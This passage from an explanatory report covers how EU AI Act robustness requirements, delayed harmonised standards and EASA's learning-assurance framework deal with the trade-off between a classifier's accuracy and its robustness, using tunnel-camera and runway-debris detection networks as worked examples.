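- **Balance between metrics.** A network that warns more readily misses fewer cars but causes more false alarms, and operators who get many false alarms may begin to ignore them.
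- **Test data.** Results from a new, well-lit tunnel may not hold in an old one with yellow lamps.
- **Threshold.** Somebody has to decide whether 30 missed cars in 1,000 is acceptable.

Each decision requires a judgement about which harms matter more, so it cannot be purely technical, however much testing is done. A network's robustness also depends on these decisions. In haze, a network may keep detecting cars but raise many more false alarms, so it is robust when measured by detection rate but not by false alarm rate.

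In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make a similar point by dividing robustness into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and which disturbances the system has to withstand. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alerts. The relevant disturbances also vary, and might include a change of scanner or radiation dose for medical scans, or spelling mistakes for text.

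The EU's standards bodies had by then adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report on neural networks. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under *any* circumstances, which no useful classifier can do. Tamponi and colleagues consider the document too generic for a provider to work out what to test. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific ones for each field, and a public collection of tests that providers can extend.

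A standard for tunnel cameras could list haze, glare and dirty lenses, which would make it harder for providers to test only in easy conditions. Writing an acceptable number of missed cars into the standard would be much more difficult, because that number depends on traffic, escape routes and what the operators do after a warning.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates its publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before the Act's general date of application. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, which would include the tunnel network, and from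 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

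One standard had reached the final stage by October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard took effect on 14 October. It covers how a company organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a particular network is accurate or robust enough.

The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in development. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists 6 January 2026 as the end of its comment period. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law before giving it legal effect.

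Even the finished standard may not help much with the trade-off. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select metrics, measure them and document the results, but to let providers decide what levels are acceptable. They expect this because standards bodies usually avoid questions of value and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but in April 2026 it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

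The word "consistently" also needs clarification. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variation in accuracy or robustness over time, but the Act doesn't specify how much variation is allowed. This matters when the tunnel company updates the network. Replacing the original version with the retrained one lowers accuracy in clear air from 99% to 97%, so the company has to change its declaration. If the update counts as a substantial modification under the Act, the company also has to repeat the conformity assessment.

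### Learning assurance in aviation

Article 15 affects aircraft manufacturers only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA has been preparing for this since before the Act existed.

Its main idea is learning assurance, which extends the planned checking of development assurance to a network's data and training. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, because the learning process adds another descent and ascent in the middle. In outline, the developers:

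1. write requirements for the learned part and define its operational design domain;
2. collect and label data, and check that the data are correct and cover that domain;
3. train the model and check it on data that played no part in the training;
4. convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft and test it again;
5. check the installed version, and the data and learning process behind it, against the original requirements.

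In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA lists robustness, the absence of unintended behaviour, and the trade-off between bias and variance among the main challenges. A model with high bias is too simple to fit the data, and one with high variance depends too much on the particular examples in its training set. The bias-variance trade-off differs from the conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the two can interact. For example, much of the robustness of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network didn't carry over to new images.

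EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal is meant to support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies and to establish a general framework that could later extend to other domains. EASA expects the proposal to "maintain the current level of safety".

In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said that authorities should ask how the developer verified that the model performs its function at "an appropriate level of performance" and has the necessary generalisation and robustness. Generalisation here means that the results hold on new inputs from the same domain. The developer's evidence should cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions and connect to the aircraft's safety assessment.

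Aviation rules also use the word "appropriate", but with a firmer constraint. EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A developer may accept a less accurate network to gain robustness, as long as each failure condition stays within its existing limit.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much the aircraft or its crew rely on the output. EASA distinguishes four levels, from automated analysis with no link to decisions (level 0), through assistance to people (level 1) and cooperation under human oversight (level 2), to operation with little or no human intervention (level 3). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the requirements also depend on how a failure would affect safety, as they do for conventional systems. EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself, since people can trust a system too much or too little.

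How to produce the evidence is less settled. EASA's guidance had left several areas where efficient methods still needed research. The MLEAP research project started from those gaps and looked for practical ways to show generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA managed the project, and Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out.

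### After the consultation

NPA 2025-07 covers only the general framework. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect this framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent publications did not include the second notice. That month, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for specific domains.

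On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper and opened it for ten weeks of comments. The new issue extends the guidance to level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It is guidance, and developers can't yet rely on it as settled rules.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard in parallel, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is intended to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from the same month gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

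The committee missed that target. In December 2026, its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027. Until then, a developer who wants to certify a learned system in Europe has to agree on much of the evidence with EASA case by case.

A network with frozen parameters will normally produce the same output every time it processes the same image on the same hardware. EUROCAE's claim that AI systems are fundamentally non-deterministic, which it gives as one reason for the new standard, is therefore misleading for such networks. The real difficulty is the lack of a complete specification. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) more accurately describes the change as a shift from functions that engineers code from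 requirements to functions that a program infers from data.

### Can anyone certify a learned system?

Specialists disagree about how far product certification can apply to such functions, and a developer would have different work to do under each position. For example, EASA's 2024 concept paper lists detecting runway debris as a possible use of machine learning. Suppose a developer has two networks for this task, with the same figures as the tunnel networks. The retrained one misses more objects in clear air (30 per 1,000 instead of 10) but fewer in haze (120 instead of 200).

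Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe hold that classical certification isn't possible for such models today, and that the realistic alternative is to audit them. An auditor can start from a statistical description of the conditions of use, set a minimum performance for each according to the risk, and test the model on independent samples. Suppose the auditor allows at most 20 missed objects per 1,000 in clear air and 150 in haze, and wants 95% confidence in both. With 1,000 test images for each condition, the results are:

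| Condition | Limit | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 20 per 1,000 | Passes: 10 missed, so probably below 17 | Fails: 30 missed |
| Haze | 150 per 1,000 | Fails: 200 missed | Passes: 120 missed, so probably below 140 |

Neither network passes. Retraining fixed one failure but caused another, so the developer needs more data, a better method or a second sensor. If the auditor had set only an overall limit of 35 missed objects per 1,000, the original network would have passed, with an average of 29, in a place where a tenth of the images are hazy. Whether the trade-off is visible therefore depends on the limits, which can't be derived from the audit itself.

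Audits also fail for more ordinary reasons. If frames from the same video end up in both the training and the test data, the test measures memorization instead of performance on new scenes. A developer may also describe the conditions of use too vaguely for anyone to sample them, or fail to notice that they have changed since the test.

An auditor could instead rate the remaining risk separately for accuracy, natural disturbances and attacks, and then weigh the ratings against each other. The original network might get "low", "high" and "high", and the retrained one "medium" for all three. This makes the conflict explicit, but the ratings have no common unit, so weighing them relies on the auditor's judgement. As in a risk budget, every rating also has to come from the same version of the network.

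EASA and Delseny et al., in their white paper, are more optimistic. They think authorities can certify learned systems within a well-defined domain if developers supply new kinds of evidence, of which robustness is only one. This makes the choice of domain decisive. If the debris detector only has to work in clear air, the original network is better and the gain from retraining has no value. The airport then needs a reliable way to recognise haze, and people or radar to inspect the runway when it occurs. If the domain includes haze, the developer has to show acceptable performance in both conditions, and it may be that neither network achieves this.

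The developer would also have to repeat much of the learning assurance after retraining. The new network would need its own results for performance, generalisation and robustness. The work on requirements and much of the work on data would remain valid, unless the developer had added new images to the training set.

The National Academies' 2025 report concludes that machine learning and safety engineering both have to change. Machine-learning researchers mostly compare models by average benchmark scores. For the debris detector, they would have to report how often it fails under each condition and how often its failures coincide with those of other sensors. Safety engineers would have to work with components that have no complete specification, and stop assuming that a safeguard against one hazard leaves the others unchanged. These changes address the cause of the problem more directly than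 the other approaches, but they amount to a programme for research and training. A developer choosing between two networks this year can adopt the recommended habits but can't yet cite an accepted method.

The disagreement is narrower than the terms "audit" and "certification" suggest. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe reject classical certification, and EASA doesn't propose to apply it unchanged. Both approaches would require the developer to define the conditions of use, test under each of them and monitor the system afterwards. They differ on what an authority can conclude from this evidence. For a detector that only prompts an inspector to look at a runway, formal approval based on such evidence seems defensible, because the inspector will catch many of its errors. For a system whose failure would be catastrophic, nobody has yet shown how tests on thousands of images could support a limit of one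 failure in a billion flight hours.
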